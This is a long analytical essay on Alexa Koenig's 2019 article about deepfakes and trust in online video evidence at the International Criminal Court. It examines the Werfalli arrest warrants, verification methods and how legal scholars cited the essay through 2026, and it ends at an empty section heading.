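# Alexa Koenig's 2019 essay on deepfakes and evidence in international criminal law

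## Online video as evidence at the International Criminal Court before August 2019

Deepfakes are videos, images or audio recordings made or altered with machine learning so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. In *Half the Truth is Often a Great Lie*, Koenig (2019) warned that deepfakes threatened lawyers' trust in online video of war crimes just as lawyers were starting to use it. Alexa Koenig, then executive director of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the essay for *AJIL Unbound*, the online companion to the *American Journal of International Law*. The six-page essay includes little background, most of it about a single court.

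The International Criminal Court (ICC) is the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its founding treaty is the Rome Statute. The ICC has no police force, and its investigators depend on states to admit and help them. They often arrive years after the event, or cannot arrive at all, because fighting continues or because the people under investigation control the territory.

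### Why investigators went online

Video offers a partial way around this. Koenig writes that since 2011 the ICC and other tribunals have increasingly used online material to corroborate witnesses and fill gaps in the evidence, and that much of it comes from survivors and perpetrators. Perpetrators' footage can be especially useful because prosecutors can usually show that people died but have more difficulty tying a particular commander to the deaths. A commenter on the ICC Forum, a website that hosts debates about the Court's work, counted this among the prosecutors' main difficulties and saw open source evidence as a possible remedy.

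Open source information is information that any member of the public can find, request or buy, such as a video on Facebook or a commercial satellite image. User-generated evidence is material that ordinary people record on their own devices and that is later used in legal proceedings, whether or not anyone put it online. A bystander's phone clip on YouTube is both. If the bystander instead gives the clip to an investigator on a memory card, it is only user-generated, while the satellite image is only open source.

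An investigator who meets the bystander can ask questions and examine the phone. A video found on Facebook is a copy, possibly posted by someone who didn't film it. It often lacks metadata, the data in a file about when, where and with what device it was made, because social media platforms often remove it. Without provenance, a documented history of the video from its capture to the courtroom, the investigator has to work out its origin from the footage itself. Geolocation and chronolocation establish where and when footage was recorded from what it shows, such as landmarks, shadows and weather. Corroboration is support from independent evidence such as witnesses, documents, physical traces or other recordings.

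Lawyers distinguish between authenticity and reliability. Evidence is authentic if it is what the party offering it says it is, and its reliability is how far it can be trusted to prove the fact in question. For example, an unaltered recording that starts ten seconds into a gunfight is authentic but poor evidence of who fired first.

### The Werfalli warrants

Koenig opens the essay with a case from Libya, which never joined the Rome Statute. The Court could act there only because the UN Security Council referred the situation to it. Koenig dates the Prosecutor's announcement of an investigation to February 2011, which is slightly early but doesn't affect the argument. The ICC's Libya page lists 26 February as the date of the referral and March as the month the investigation opened. An ICC bulletin from the time dates the announcement, by then Prosecutor Luis Moreno-Ocampo, to 3 March.

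Mahmoud Al-Werfalli was a commander in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, an elite unit that took part in General Khalifa Haftar's campaign to drive rival armed groups out of Benghazi. In the ICC's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017), dated 15 August, three judges found reasonable grounds to believe that Werfalli had shot six people dead and ordered the murder of 27 others in seven incidents between June 2016 and July 2017. The judges relied on video to describe all seven incidents. In the video of the last and largest incident, Werfalli reads from a sheet of paper and calls out the order to fire, and hooded men shoot rows of kneeling prisoners in orange jumpsuits, killing 20.

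The videos helped establish when the incidents took place as well as what happened. The judges place the first killing "on or before 3 June 2016", and 3 June is the day the video appeared on Facebook. In the video of the last incident, Werfalli says that the decree he is reading will be carried out that day, 17 July 2017. That video was posted six days later. The judges also took the posting of the executions as one sign that Werfalli would ignore a summons, which made an arrest necessary.

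According to Koenig, international lawyers considered this warrant a milestone because it was the first time the ICC had cited videos from social media as a basis for its charges. She cites only the warrant for this, and in it the judges do not discuss whether they were doing anything new. The charges also did not rest on the videos alone. The judges listed witness interviews, internal orders, posts by the brigade's media centre, and reports by international and non-governmental organisations. The judges did not discuss whether the videos were genuine.

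The judges addressed that question a year later. On 23 January 2018, two car bombs killed at least 30 people outside a mosque in Benghazi. The next day, a man in camouflage shot ten blindfolded prisoners in front of the same mosque while a crowd chanted. In the ICC's *Second Warrant of Arrest* (2018), issued on 4 July, the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that this man was Werfalli. The Prosecutor had submitted a report from an independent institute, which the judges did not name. The institute's experts had analysed the video of the shooting and its key frames, and found no trace of forgery or manipulation in the locations, weapons or persons shown. A witness confirmed the location. The judges held that this was enough for them to rely on the video "at this stage of the proceedings".

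The forensic report could not show who fired. The camera catches the gunman mostly from behind, and the judges noted that nobody could identify Werfalli by his face. For that they turned to other evidence, including a statement by the spokesman of Haftar's Libyan National Army that Werfalli had admitted the killings, a letter that Haftar had allegedly sent to the Prosecutor, and a UN report. So even a video that passed its forensic examination needed help with the fact that mattered most. (Koenig's summary departs from the warrant in two details. She describes the video as pulled from social media, whereas the judges do not give its origin, and she attributes the statement to Al-Saiqa.)

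The second warrant also illustrates why a recording can matter so much. Haftar had ordered a military prosecutor to investigate the mosque killings. As far as the judges could tell, the prosecutor closed the investigation one day after Werfalli surrendered. Nobody had interviewed any onlookers about the shooting or forensically examined the bodies.

No defence lawyer had the chance to challenge this evidence, because ICC judges decide on an arrest warrant after hearing only the prosecution, and on 24 March 2021 reports began to circulate that unknown assailants had killed Werfalli in Benghazi. A year later, Libya had still not sent official confirmation. The public version of the ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Prosecution notification of the Death of Mahmoud Mustafa Busayf Al-Werfalli* (2022) therefore again relies on social media, citing condolences on Facebook from the army's spokesman,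 a video of a man who said he was in charge of the burial, and another of Werfalli's mother. The judges ended the proceedings on 15 June 2022.

Some of the execution videos may still reach a courtroom. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor (2025) announced that judges had unsealed a 2020 warrant for Saif Suleiman Sneidel, an alleged close associate of Werfalli in the brigade, over 23 deaths in three of the same executions. The dates and death count match the first, sixth and seventh incidents in Werfalli's first warrant. The announcement contains no reference to video, though it is hard to see how prosecutors would prove those killings without it. Sneidel was still at large when the Office made the announcement in August 2025, and it called on the Libyan authorities to arrest him.

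### Al Mahdi's guilty plea

Online footage also went uncontested in court in an earlier case. Prosecutors charged Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi with a war crime for his part in destroying mausoleums in Timbuktu, Mali, in 2012. They had satellite images and videos from the internet, with geolocation reports that connected him to particular buildings. To present this evidence, they worked with a design studio on SITU Research's *ICC Digital Platform*, an interactive display that combined satellite imagery, photographs and open source videos.

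Al Mahdi pleaded guilty, and the judges convicted him in September 2016. The Rome Statute requires judges to satisfy themselves that the facts support a guilty plea, so they examined the evidence, but the defence had no reason to challenge it. In June 2023, Koenig told The Intercept (2023) that many in the field were still watching to see how parties would challenge visual and digital evidence and how judges would assess it. Digital evidence has figured in several ICC judgments since, including the July 2025 convictions that Irving and Rewald discuss in *Digital Evidence Before the ICC* (2025).

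### The rules a contested video would meet

If Werfalli had stood trial, the judges would have had few fixed rules to apply to the videos. Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute allows them to rule on the relevance or admissibility of any evidence. They weigh its probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove something they have to decide, against any prejudice it may cause to a fair trial or to the fair evaluation of a witness's testimony. No article deals specifically with authenticity, which judges consider mainly as part of probative value, since a video that is not what the prosecutor claims proves little. The Court's procedural rules also bar judges from imposing a legal requirement of corroboration, so in principle one sufficiently convincing video could prove a crime.

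In the Court's first trials, the judges ruled on the admissibility of each item as the parties offered it. The Appeals Chamber held in 2011, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, that a trial chamber may instead leave the question until the end of the trial, and by 2019 several chambers did so. Each side submits its material and can object to the other's, and the judges weigh everything when they write the final judgment. A decent argument for this is that ICC trials have no jury to shield from bad evidence, and a doubtful video may seem more or less reliable after a witness testifies a year later. The approach mostly disadvantages the defence, which must decide how much effort to put into challenging a video without knowing whether the judges will use it. In a judgment that draws on thousands of items, the judges may also write very little about any one of them.

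The standard of proof rises as a case proceeds. To issue an arrest warrant, the judges need "reasonable grounds to believe" that the suspect committed the crime. This is the only standard that was ever applied to the Werfalli videos. To send a case to trial, the judges need "substantial grounds". Article 66 requires them to be convinced of guilt beyond reasonable doubt before they convict, and it puts the burden of proving guilt on the Prosecutor. Article 67(1)(i) gives the accused a right not to bear "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal".

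An accused who calls a video fake therefore does not have to prove it. The prosecution has to persuade the judges that they can rely on the video, or prove the case without it. The claim alone is not a winning defence, because the judges still ask whether the doubt is reasonable. It takes less to make that doubt reasonable when the video would have been easy to fake.

### How people made deepfakes in 2019

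Koenig defines deepfakes by one technique, the generative adversarial network. It consists of two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers. The first, the generator, turns random input into a sample, such as an image of a face. The second, the discriminator, receives both real images from a dataset and the generator's samples, and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be real. After each round, the discriminator adjusts to score real images higher and generated ones lower, and the generator adjusts to produce samples that score higher.

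In the original formulation, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, both networks are trained on the same quantity: the average of log D(x) over real images plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones. Here D(x) is the discriminator's score for an image x, and G(z) is the image the generator makes from random input z. The discriminator is trained to increase this quantity and the generator to decrease it. Over many rounds, the generated images come to resemble the dataset, and in the ideal limit the discriminator scores every image at one half, meaning it is guessing. The generator is therefore trained to beat a detector, which is a problem for anyone hoping that detection software will settle whether an image is real.

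The definition is narrower than the practice was, because many of the face-swapping programs that spread online from late 2017 used autoencoders instead. One network learns to compress pictures of two people into a common code for pose and expression, and two others each learn to redraw one of the faces from that code. When the code from the first person's footage is fed into the network that draws the second person, the second person's face appears to do what the first one did. Newer methods have since overtaken both techniques and made it much easier to produce other synthetic media, a wider class that covers AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video, including scenes with no real original.

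Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors whose work Koenig relies on heavily, coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a wrongdoer gains by dismissing real footage as fake once people know that convincing fakes are possible. Koenig's essay does not use the term, but the ICC's rules leave room for this tactic. A guilty commander facing a genuine execution video needs only to make the judges doubt it, and they may not order him to prove that it is false, whereas someone trying to frame an innocent commander has to forge a video and get it past the investigators.

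## What the essay argued in August 2019

Koenig builds her argument on a hypothetical in which someone altered the Werfalli videos so that he appeared to commit killings his opponents had carried out. She thinks this unlikely in his case, but writes that such fakes could lead judges to convict an innocent person and could make people lose trust in whole fields that depend on video, such as journalism, human rights advocacy and law.

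Judges who refuse to rely on online video will never convict anyone because of a fake, but they will also lose the footage that Koenig wants them to use. So most of the essay is about how lawyers can keep using real footage without being fooled by fakes.

The amount of material makes this harder. Koenig writes that by late 2018 people were posting more than 6,000 tweets a second and uploading more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. (Her source for the YouTube figure is a forecast from 2015.) The most useful item may not look like evidence of a crime, such as a satellite image of bare earth that suggests a mass grave, or a picture of two people smoking that connects a commander to one of the killers. Koenig is writing about how hard such items are to find, but they would also be good things to forge. Investigators can check a video of an execution by looking for bodies and grieving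 families. It is much harder to disprove a fake picture of two people smoking, because nobody is likely to remember that they weren't together on a given afternoon.

Koenig gives three reasons why deepfakes are hard to detect: few lawyers are trained to check images, the tools for making fakes are getting better and cheaper, and people increasingly distrust facts and those who report them. The third reason seems out of place, because declining trust makes people less likely to believe an expert who has exposed a fake but doesn't make the fake harder to detect.

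The point about tools was already well supported. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) describe a *New York Times* reporter who used a desktop program to put his face on the actor Chris Pratt's body. He needed 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt. The result was semi-realistic, and he got a better one with help from an experienced editor. A minute of video at 25 frames a second contains 1,500 pictures, so a commander who often appears on camera has already supplied much of the raw material. Frames from a single clip are less useful than the same number of separate photographs, though, because they are so similar.

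### Liability for people who make fakes

Koenig proposes legal, educational and technical responses. The legal response is to make people liable for creating or spreading harmful fakes, in the hope of deterring them. Such a law could also punish legitimate speech, so to limit it she looks to David Kaye, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, and the American law professor Marc Jonathan Blitz.

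Kaye (2018), in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, applied the usual test in human rights law to artificial intelligence. A state may restrict expression only through a clear law, for a legitimate purpose such as national security or the rights of others, and by the least intrusive means that will achieve it. He was wary of a single comprehensive law on AI and thought rules for particular sectors might work better. His report is mostly about how online platforms select, remove and target content, and doesn't discuss deepfakes.

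Koenig also cites a joint declaration by a coalition that she says included the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. She probably means the one in Freedex's *Freedom of expression monitors issue joint declaration on fake news* (2017). That text lists Kaye himself as the UN participant, alongside his counterparts from three regional organisations. He warned that efforts to counter fake news could lead to censorship.

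Blitz's *Lies, Line Drawing, and (Deep) Fake News* (2018) started from the US Supreme Court's 2012 decision in favour of Xavier Alvarez, who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. He reads the case to mean that the government generally can't punish a lie about a matter of public concern unless it causes a harm the law already recognises, as fraud, defamation and perjury do. He suggested that forgeries might be an exception. Someone who doubts a claim on Twitter can wait for video to confirm it, but if anyone can fake the video, it is hard to see how else they could check. The government might therefore sometimes punish a forged recording for the forgery alone, much as it can punish someone for impersonating a police officer without showing that anyone lost money.

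Koenig makes Blitz's proposal sound firmer and more conventional than it is. She writes that for Blitz a deepfake "should" lose protection as a forgery. He wrote "may", called the idea tentative and attached three caveats, including that film-makers would probably keep strong protection. She also says he argues for distinguishing fakes that harm "persons and property" from those that don't. Those words come from his account of John Locke's political theory, and his own proposal would sometimes let the government act without proof of any such harm. She also writes that Blitz, "like Kaye", notes that some lies have value, but Blitz was summarising another scholar, Helen Norton, and Kaye doesn't make that point in the report Koenig cites.

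None of this undermines Koenig's main point, which is that a law should leave harmless fakes alone and punish those that damage security, property or democracy. Her example of a harmless fake is Princess Leia in the *Star Wars* film *Rogue One*. (She places this after Carrie Fisher's death, but the film came out eleven days before Fisher died, and its makers used conventional computer graphics.)

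She complains that national laws were piecemeal and narrow. Her one example is a British bill on image-based sexual abuse that, she writes, included penalties for pornographic deepfakes. The headline of the newspaper article she cites mentions only a call to add such penalties to a bill on upskirting, and the Voyeurism (Offences) Act 2019, which came out of that campaign, doesn't include them. That omission still supports her complaint that laws were narrow, perhaps better than she intended. She wants laws to cover other harms too, and lists identity theft, breaches of trademark and copyright, election manipulation, loss of trust in institutions and damage to international relations. She doesn't list false convictions, which she raised at the start.

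Online platforms control what people see and operate across borders, so Koenig wants legal responses to be designed around the companies and wants countries to coordinate how they detect and respond to fakes. She doesn't say what the companies should have to do. If they had to delete suspected fakes, investigators could lose real evidence. Kaye warned of a high risk that automated moderation will remove content that breaks no rules, because the systems are bad at handling context and companies lose little by removing too much.

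Liability is also unlikely to deter the forgers who matter most to a war-crimes court. A member of an armed group who has committed murder to hold a city has little reason to fear a further penalty for faking a video, and Werfalli died without being brought to The Hague. Existing law also covers part of the problem. Article 70 of the Rome Statute makes it an offence for a party to present evidence to the ICC that it knows is false or forged. But if a forger uploaded a video and an honest investigator found it, nobody in the courtroom would know it was forged. Article 70 also covers tampering or interfering with the collection of evidence, which might apply to that forger, provided someone could identify and arrest him.

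### Checking the source and the content

The educational response is the most developed of the three. Koenig calls law schools "woefully unprepared" and wants them to teach lawyers to find and verify digital material. She also wants an international coalition of lawyers with these skills. Journalists had used these skills for years, and she thinks they are not hard to learn.

She recommends that investigators keep "multiple working hypotheses" about whether material is credible. The geologist Thomas Chamberlin popularized the phrase in 1890 as a remedy for researchers who grow fond of their first explanation. Koenig doesn't work through an example, but the Werfalli videos can serve as one. A video of an execution might be genuine, or it might show a real killing from another war. The people in it might be acting, or someone might have replaced the killer's face. Investigators can use landmarks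 to identify footage from another war, and the victims' bodies or relatives to rule out actors. To detect a replaced face, they would need different evidence, such as an earlier copy of the video with another man in it.

To test these possibilities, investigators check the source and then the content. They ask whether they know the source and have relied on that person successfully before. If not, they look for signs that the person could have been there. When someone claims to have filmed in a Liberian village, for example, investigators may be able to confirm that the person spends time in Liberia by searching social media for their profile pictures, phone numbers and usernames. Koenig doesn't include the source's motives in this check, which is a strange gap given her hypothetical. Werfalli's opponents had also been fighting in Benghazi, so one of them could easily show that he was in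 the right city.

To check the content, investigators start with any metadata, which can provide leads, though people can fake it. Then they use geolocation and chronolocation to test the claimed place and time. They can also take stills from a video and search online for matching images, which may turn up the original that a forger altered.

Koenig's example of such a test is a picture with abundant sunlight that someone claims to have taken at 6 a.m. in Sweden in December. She says that it would be suspect and leaves it there. The following calculation is not hers, but it shows how strong the check is. The sun's height above the horizon, h, follows from

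sin h = sin φ × sin δ + cos φ × cos δ × cos H

Here φ is the latitude, which for Stockholm is 59.3°. The sun's declination, δ, is the latitude at which it stands directly overhead at noon, and at the December solstice it is −23.4°. H is the hour angle, which is zero at noon and changes by 15° an hour. At 6 a.m. it is −90°, and its cosine is zero, so

sin h = 0.860 × (−0.398) = −0.342

which puts the sun about 20° below the horizon. That is full night. (These are solar times. Stockholm's clocks run about a quarter of an hour behind the sun at that time of year, which changes the answer by less than two degrees.) The picture would fail the test anywhere else in Sweden too.

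The same formula can expose less obvious mistakes. If the source says the picture shows Stockholm at noon on the winter solstice, H is zero and the sun stands at 90° − 59.3° − 23.4° = 7.3°. A 2-metre post then casts a shadow of 2 / tan 7.3°, or about 15.6 metres on level ground. If the shadow in the picture is only 4 metres long, the sun was at about 27°, and the date or the place must be wrong. The noon sun in Stockholm reaches that height in early March and early October, and the sun also passes through it every summer morning and evening, so the shadow's length alone can't establish the real date.

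Shadows are much less useful for detecting the fake that Koenig fears most. If a forger takes a real video of an execution in Benghazi and replaces only the killer's face, the shadows, buildings and weather will still be real. Geolocation and chronolocation will confirm the place and time, which may make an investigator more confident in a false video. These methods work best against a simpler deception, real footage posted with a false description.

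Koenig argues that investigators can check a video against other posts from the same place and time, since many people may have filmed the same event. Her "gold standard" is agreement among documentary, physical and testimonial evidence. To frame a commander under that standard, a forger would need a convincing video, a witness willing to lie, and bullets or bodies that match the story.

### Detection software

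Koenig lists three tools under technical responses. InVID is an online service for checking the integrity of digital content. The other two came from Gfycat, a website for short looping videos. Maru uses machine learning to find imperfections in a video's frames. Angora blocks out the face, which is the part a forger has most likely replaced, and searches the internet for the rest of the picture. If the search finds the same body and room with a different face, the investigator has probably found the original.

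Angora suits the fakes that were common at the time, in which people put celebrities' faces into pornographic films that were already online. It could not find the original if an armed group altered its own unpublished footage.

Koenig calls such tools promising first steps. She also passes on a warning from Hany Farid, an expert in image forensics, that no forensic technology is perfect and that determined forgers will design their fakes to fool detectors. Farid is considerably more pessimistic in her source, Chesney and Citron, where he says that technology able to tell real from fake conclusively is "decades away".

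She also notes that some flaws are visible without software. The people in deepfakes may keep their eyes open for longer than real people do, or breathe at an unusual rate. Forgers who read about such flaws can try to correct them, and the flaws help expose a deepfake only when the camera shows the relevant part of the body. In the mosque video from the second Werfalli warrant, the gunman has his back to the camera most of the time, so viewers couldn't check how often he blinks. Framing someone with a video like that would hardly require a deepfake, because filming a man of similar build in the same uniform might be enough.

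### Why lawyers might be safer than journalists

Koenig concludes that, "at least for now", journalists are in far more danger of being duped than international lawyers. A journalist may have minutes to decide whether a video is real, while a lawyer can verify and corroborate it systematically. She seems right about how often each will be fooled. Later in 2019, news outlets showed footage that they believed was of a Turkish attack in northern Syria, but it turned out to come from a gun range in Kentucky. An investigator with a few weeks to check the footage would probably have found that out.

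But more time helps only if the evidence survives, and witnesses may disappear or users may delete their accounts before the ICC's investigators arrive. Lawyers may also rely on material gathered by people in a hurry. Koenig describes how human rights groups find, preserve and verify footage that they hope courts will use. If a news outlet and a human rights group both accept a fake, and a UN report then cites them, a prosecutor may mistake one video for three separate sources. Careful investigators trace each account back to its origin, which takes up some of the extra time. A court's mistake may also keep an innocent person in prison for years before anyone discovers it, whereas a journalist can publish a correction the next day.

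Koenig concedes that groups could secretly coordinate to plant several fakes that support one another. She calls this a long-term risk and replies that "even then contradictory content will often be available". She gives no evidence for "often", and the availability of such content must depend on the crime. A killing in front of a crowd, like the one at the mosque, may leave recordings that the forgers don't control, but if only the killers were present, no outsider could have filmed it. As fakes get easier to make, agreement between several anonymous videos should also count for less, because one group could have made them all. Physical evidence and witnesses whom lawyers can question are less vulnerable to this, which is a good reason to take her gold standard seriously.

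### The Franklin quotation

The essay's title comes from Benjamin Franklin, whom Koenig quotes in her conclusion. Contorno (2013), in *'Half a truth is often a great lie'*, found the line in the July 1758 pages of *Poor Richard's Almanack*, as "Half the Truth is often a great Lie". Koenig calls deepfakes its modern digital form, because they merge real images of one person with real images of another to make a false one.

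Franklin's line describes a face swap well, but it doesn't fit a scene that a program has invented from scratch, because no part of that scene is real. The line probably suits an otherwise unaltered video even better, if whoever posted it cut the part that showed who fired first.

### What Koenig left out

The essay's "legal responses" all concern people who make or spread fakes. Koenig doesn't discuss how judges should handle a suspected fake or an accusation that a video is fake. She proposes no rule of admissibility, such as requiring a party to document a video's provenance before judges will consider it, and she doesn't address the burden of proof or how much support an accusation of forgery needs before the prosecution has to answer it.

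She also doesn't propose giving the defence access to forensic experts. An innocent defendant has the most to lose from a fake, yet the essay's safeguards are mainly for investigators. Defence lawyers could learn the same skills, but many don't have the staff or money to repeat a forensic examination. The Rome Statute requires the Prosecutor to investigate evidence of innocence as well as guilt, but this does little to protect a defendant when the prosecution's own experts have already been fooled.

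Koenig wants both awareness and training about deepfakes, for lay people as well as professionals. She cites Chesney and Citron's article but doesn't address its argument that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. Training in how to check a video should help people reject false accusations of forgery, but simply telling them that fakes exist could make those accusations more persuasive.

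The essay leaves out rules of evidence, a large omission in a piece about trusting video in court. It is short, though, and Koenig notes that many other kinds of response are outside its scope. Even if every investigator followed her advice, nobody could show whether some videos were real or fake, and she gives judges no guidance on what to do with them.

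## How legal scholars have used the essay, 2019 to 2026

Until 2026, writers cited Koenig's essay as a warning about deepfakes, a definition of them, or a source on how to check online material. None of them supplied the guidance for judges that her essay lacks. At least four works cite the essay in their notes, and all four credit Koenig with something she didn't write.

### Early citations

The essay was one of five in a symposium on how human rights groups and other non-state actors can use new technology to prevent atrocities. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Non-State Actors and New Technologies*, Larissa van den Herik and Alexandra Huneeus (2019) quote Koenig's definition of deepfakes accurately and present the essay mainly as a warning. But they also write that malicious actors can use deepfakes to "suppress or falsify evidence", and Koenig writes only about falsifying it. The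 closest she comes to suppression is a hypothetical in which a forger puts Werfalli's face on another man, which would also hide the real killer. Koenig thanks both scholars for their feedback, so they knew the essay and were probably just summarizing it loosely. They also say that her proposals would help non-state actors "detect and deter atrocity". That fits the symposium's theme better than Koenig's essay, which is about how to prove crimes after they happen.

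In a comment on the ICC Forum from around mid-2020, Jill Mierke used the essay mostly as a source on verification. Mierke cites it for checking footage against weather records and satellite images. Koenig does recommend checking weather records, but mentions satellite images only as possible evidence of a mass grave. Mierke also cites the essay when explaining that the ICC relies on human rights groups and other partners because the Court can't do enough digital forensics itself. Koenig describes the work of those groups but doesn't discuss the Court's own capacity.

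Mierke misstates Koenig's position on legislation. Mierke describes laws that punish people for making deepfakes, then cites Koenig as a scholar who finds that approach too piecemeal. Koenig had proposed that approach and complained only that the existing laws were too narrow. Koenig had mistakenly described a call to penalize pornographic deepfakes as part of a bill. Mierke, citing the same newspaper article, goes further and writes that a bill "passed in the UK" had created such penalties.

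Mikiko Galpin, then a law student at Temple University, was the most optimistic reader. *The Social Media Battlefield*, Galpin's article dated 2023, adopts Koenig's definition of deepfakes, which covers only fakes made with generative adversarial networks. By 2023 much of the progress in fake images came from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture, as Vazquez Llorente (2024) explains in *Deepfakes in the Dock*.

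Galpin also correctly cites Koenig for the claim that education and technology can reduce the danger. But Galpin then writes that InVID, Maru and Angora "can determine the veracity" of an image or video, and that software and careful observation can currently catch "most, if not all, fakes". Koenig was far more cautious about the tools. For the second claim, Galpin cites the page where Koenig compares lawyers with journalists. Koenig argues there that lawyers have more time to corroborate a video, which doesn't imply that anyone can spot a fake by examining it.

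### From believing fakes to doubting real footage

Seyed Mohammad Sadegh Dashti of the University of Tehran makes the most ambitious use of the essay in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which credits Koenig with first connecting deepfakes, open source information and international criminal law. Koenig doesn't claim to be first. She refers readers to a 2018 article by Rebecca Hamilton, an American law professor, for the general point that new practices threatened the use of online evidence. Dashti may well be right, though it is hard to show that nobody made the connection earlier.

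Dashti is mainly worried about guilty people who dismiss real footage as fake. Koenig's hypothetical involved the opposite mistake, in which judges believe a fake and convict an innocent man, but Dashti cites her for his concern too. According to Dashti, Koenig explained that deepfakes could "undermine trust in authentic open-source evidence", and she used Werfalli's case to show what happens when people can contest real videos by alleging that they are synthetic.

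Koenig's essay supports the point about trust fairly well, since most of the online videos she fears lawyers will stop trusting are presumably real. She comes closest to Dashti's concern near the end of her section on education, where she writes that confidence in facts will help counter the "truth decay and trust decay" that malevolent actors depend on. The phrase comes from Chesney and Citron's discussion of the liar's dividend.

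Koenig doesn't use Werfalli's case in the way Dashti describes, however. In her hypothetical, the Werfalli videos are forged, so Werfalli would be telling the truth if he called them fake. Nobody in her essay calls a genuine video fake. (The hypothetical directly follows a definition that van den Herik and Huneeus place on page 251, and Dashti cites pages 252 to 255.) For the liar's dividend, Dashti cites Chesney and Citron.

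Dashti's proposal doesn't depend on what Koenig wrote, so the misreading does it little direct harm. But anyone who knows the essay only through Dashti will picture a person who calls evidence a deepfake as a guilty commander. The innocent defendant in Koenig's essay would make the same claim, and any procedure has to work for him too.

Other writers have worried, without citing Koenig, that people will dismiss real evidence as fake. One is Raquel Vazquez Llorente, a lawyer at the human rights organisation WITNESS. She thinks deepfakes will flood investigators with material and help guilty people win acquittals, and she considers the dismissal of real content a larger threat than the acceptance of fakes. One of her examples is from late 2018, when the office of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, released a video of him, partly to counter claims that he was ill. The opposition dismissed it as a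 deepfake, and an attempted military coup followed. Experts never agreed on whether anyone had used AI to alter the video, though Vazquez Llorente thinks it was probably not a deepfake.

### What courts should do about it

American scholars had meanwhile begun to argue about how much courts need to change. In *"Deepfakes" in the Courtroom* (2020), Riana Pfefferkorn warned against panic. Courts have always dealt with forgeries, and as Dashti summarises her view, they already have authentication requirements, expert witnesses, cross-examination and sanctions. In *Deepfakes on Trial* (2023), Rebecca Delfino proposed that judges decide whether disputed evidence is genuine, a decision that juries often make in American trials.

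Delfino's proposal would change less at the ICC, where judges already decide both the law and the facts. It would mainly affect timing. Judges who followed it would rule on a suspicious video when a party offered it instead of waiting for the final judgment. This would help the defence but might lead them to exclude real footage too early.

Pfefferkorn is right that courts have the necessary tools, but using them costs money. Anyone can call a video fake for free, while answering the accusation may take the original file, platform records, laboratory work and an expert. Dashti points out that courts can also be too quick to dismiss such accusations. If judges ignored every accusation until someone proved it, a defence team without experts could never challenge a real forgery.

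Hamilton and Okeowo (2025), in *Digital Evidence*, examine how deepfakes affect people who film abuses. They write that people who record evidence now face pressure to prove it "beyond any conceivable doubt", which is more than the ICC requires even for a conviction. They don't cite Koenig's essay, even though Hamilton wrote for the same symposium and they cite a later article that Koenig co-wrote.

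Their main example is from Nigeria. On 20 October 2020, security forces opened fire on unarmed protesters at the Lekki Toll Gate in Lagos, and a musician known as DJ Switch broadcast it live on Instagram. The army at first denied being there, and a minister accused her of spreading fake news. Many activists felt vindicated only four weeks later, when a CNN investigation supported their videos and linked bullet casings at the scene to weapons the army commonly used. The activists had filmed the evidence but needed a foreign broadcaster to defend it. Casting doubt on their footage had not required anyone to make a deepfake, or even allege one.

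Hamilton and Okeowo conclude that standards built to satisfy international judges shouldn't become the only standard of truth, because they tend to move control of the evidence from local people to experts in rich countries. They say the main thing communities lack is basic skills such as reverse image searching. Koenig also wanted to train lay people, so the three largely agree on the remedy. But another of Hamilton and Okeowo's examples shows a weakness in her methods. WITNESS helped Rohingya people from Myanmar build an archive of videos of the atrocities against them. The military had bulldozed or burned some of the villages in the videos, and online maps used the government's village names instead of the Rohingya ones. Investigators couldn't match landmarks that no longer existed, so people who remembered where the villages had stood went there and sent back coordinates.

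### Dashti's three stages

Dashti tries to find a middle course for the ICC. He uses the term "synthetic doubt" for an objection that an item of evidence may be AI-generated or AI-altered, and he divides the work of resolving such objections between the parties and the judges.

First, the party offering the item explains where it came from, how it was collected and stored, and why it is reliable enough for its purpose. Dashti would ask for more detail about a recording of a commander giving an illegal order than about a background photograph. If the item carries signed data about its origin and editing, such as records that follow the C2PA technical standard, the party should preserve and disclose that data. Such records can show that the statements in them haven't changed since they were signed, but not that the statements are true.

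The other party then has to give a reason to doubt the specific item, not just say that deepfakes exist. A sufficient reason could be inconsistent metadata, conflicting versions, visible anomalies, a history of manipulated posts from the same source, or a documented alert from detection software about a particular face or frame. Without such a reason, the judges don't carry out an enhanced review, but the objecting party can still argue that the item deserves little weight.

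If there is good reason to doubt an item, the judges respond in proportion to its importance and the seriousness of the doubt. They can order a party to disclose records, hear an expert, look for corroboration or give the item less weight. Dashti thinks they should rarely exclude it.

Dashti uses the Werfalli videos as an example, which can be extended to a trial. The Prosecutor would have begun with the dates on which the videos appeared on Facebook, records of who downloaded them, and evidence of where the killings took place. The investigative group Bellingcat had already published an account in October 2017 of how it located one of the execution sites. The Prosecutor would probably also have given each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, to show that nobody had altered the file since investigators collected it. But as Dashti notes, a hash can't show that a file was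 authentic when someone uploaded it, so it wouldn't protect against the forgery Koenig imagined.

Dashti would require less for arrest warrants. He wants the judges at least to record why they think digital material is reliable, which they did in the second Werfalli warrant but not in the first.

Werfalli's lawyers could not have triggered a review just by mentioning deepfakes. That argument would have been especially weak for the seven videos in the first warrant, because the last of them appeared in July 2017, before face-swapping programs spread online. It would have been a little stronger for the mosque video of January 2018.

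The defence would have had an easy way past the threshold, though. Dashti counts a missing original file as a concrete reason for doubt, and when investigators copy a video from Facebook, the original is usually missing. If a missing original is enough by itself, the defence can demand a review of nearly every video from social media, and the threshold screens out very little of the material that worries him most. If it isn't enough, a defendant may have nothing else to point to. Dashti could answer that the judges can keep the review short when a video has plenty of corroboration. That seems right, but his proposal would then depend mostly on its third stage.

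The procedure would also have done little to identify the gunman in the mosque video, because his face is hard to see even if the recording is genuine. Dashti accepts a similar limit for staged events, where the recording is authentic but someone has arranged what it shows.

### Whether asking for reasons shifts the burden of proof

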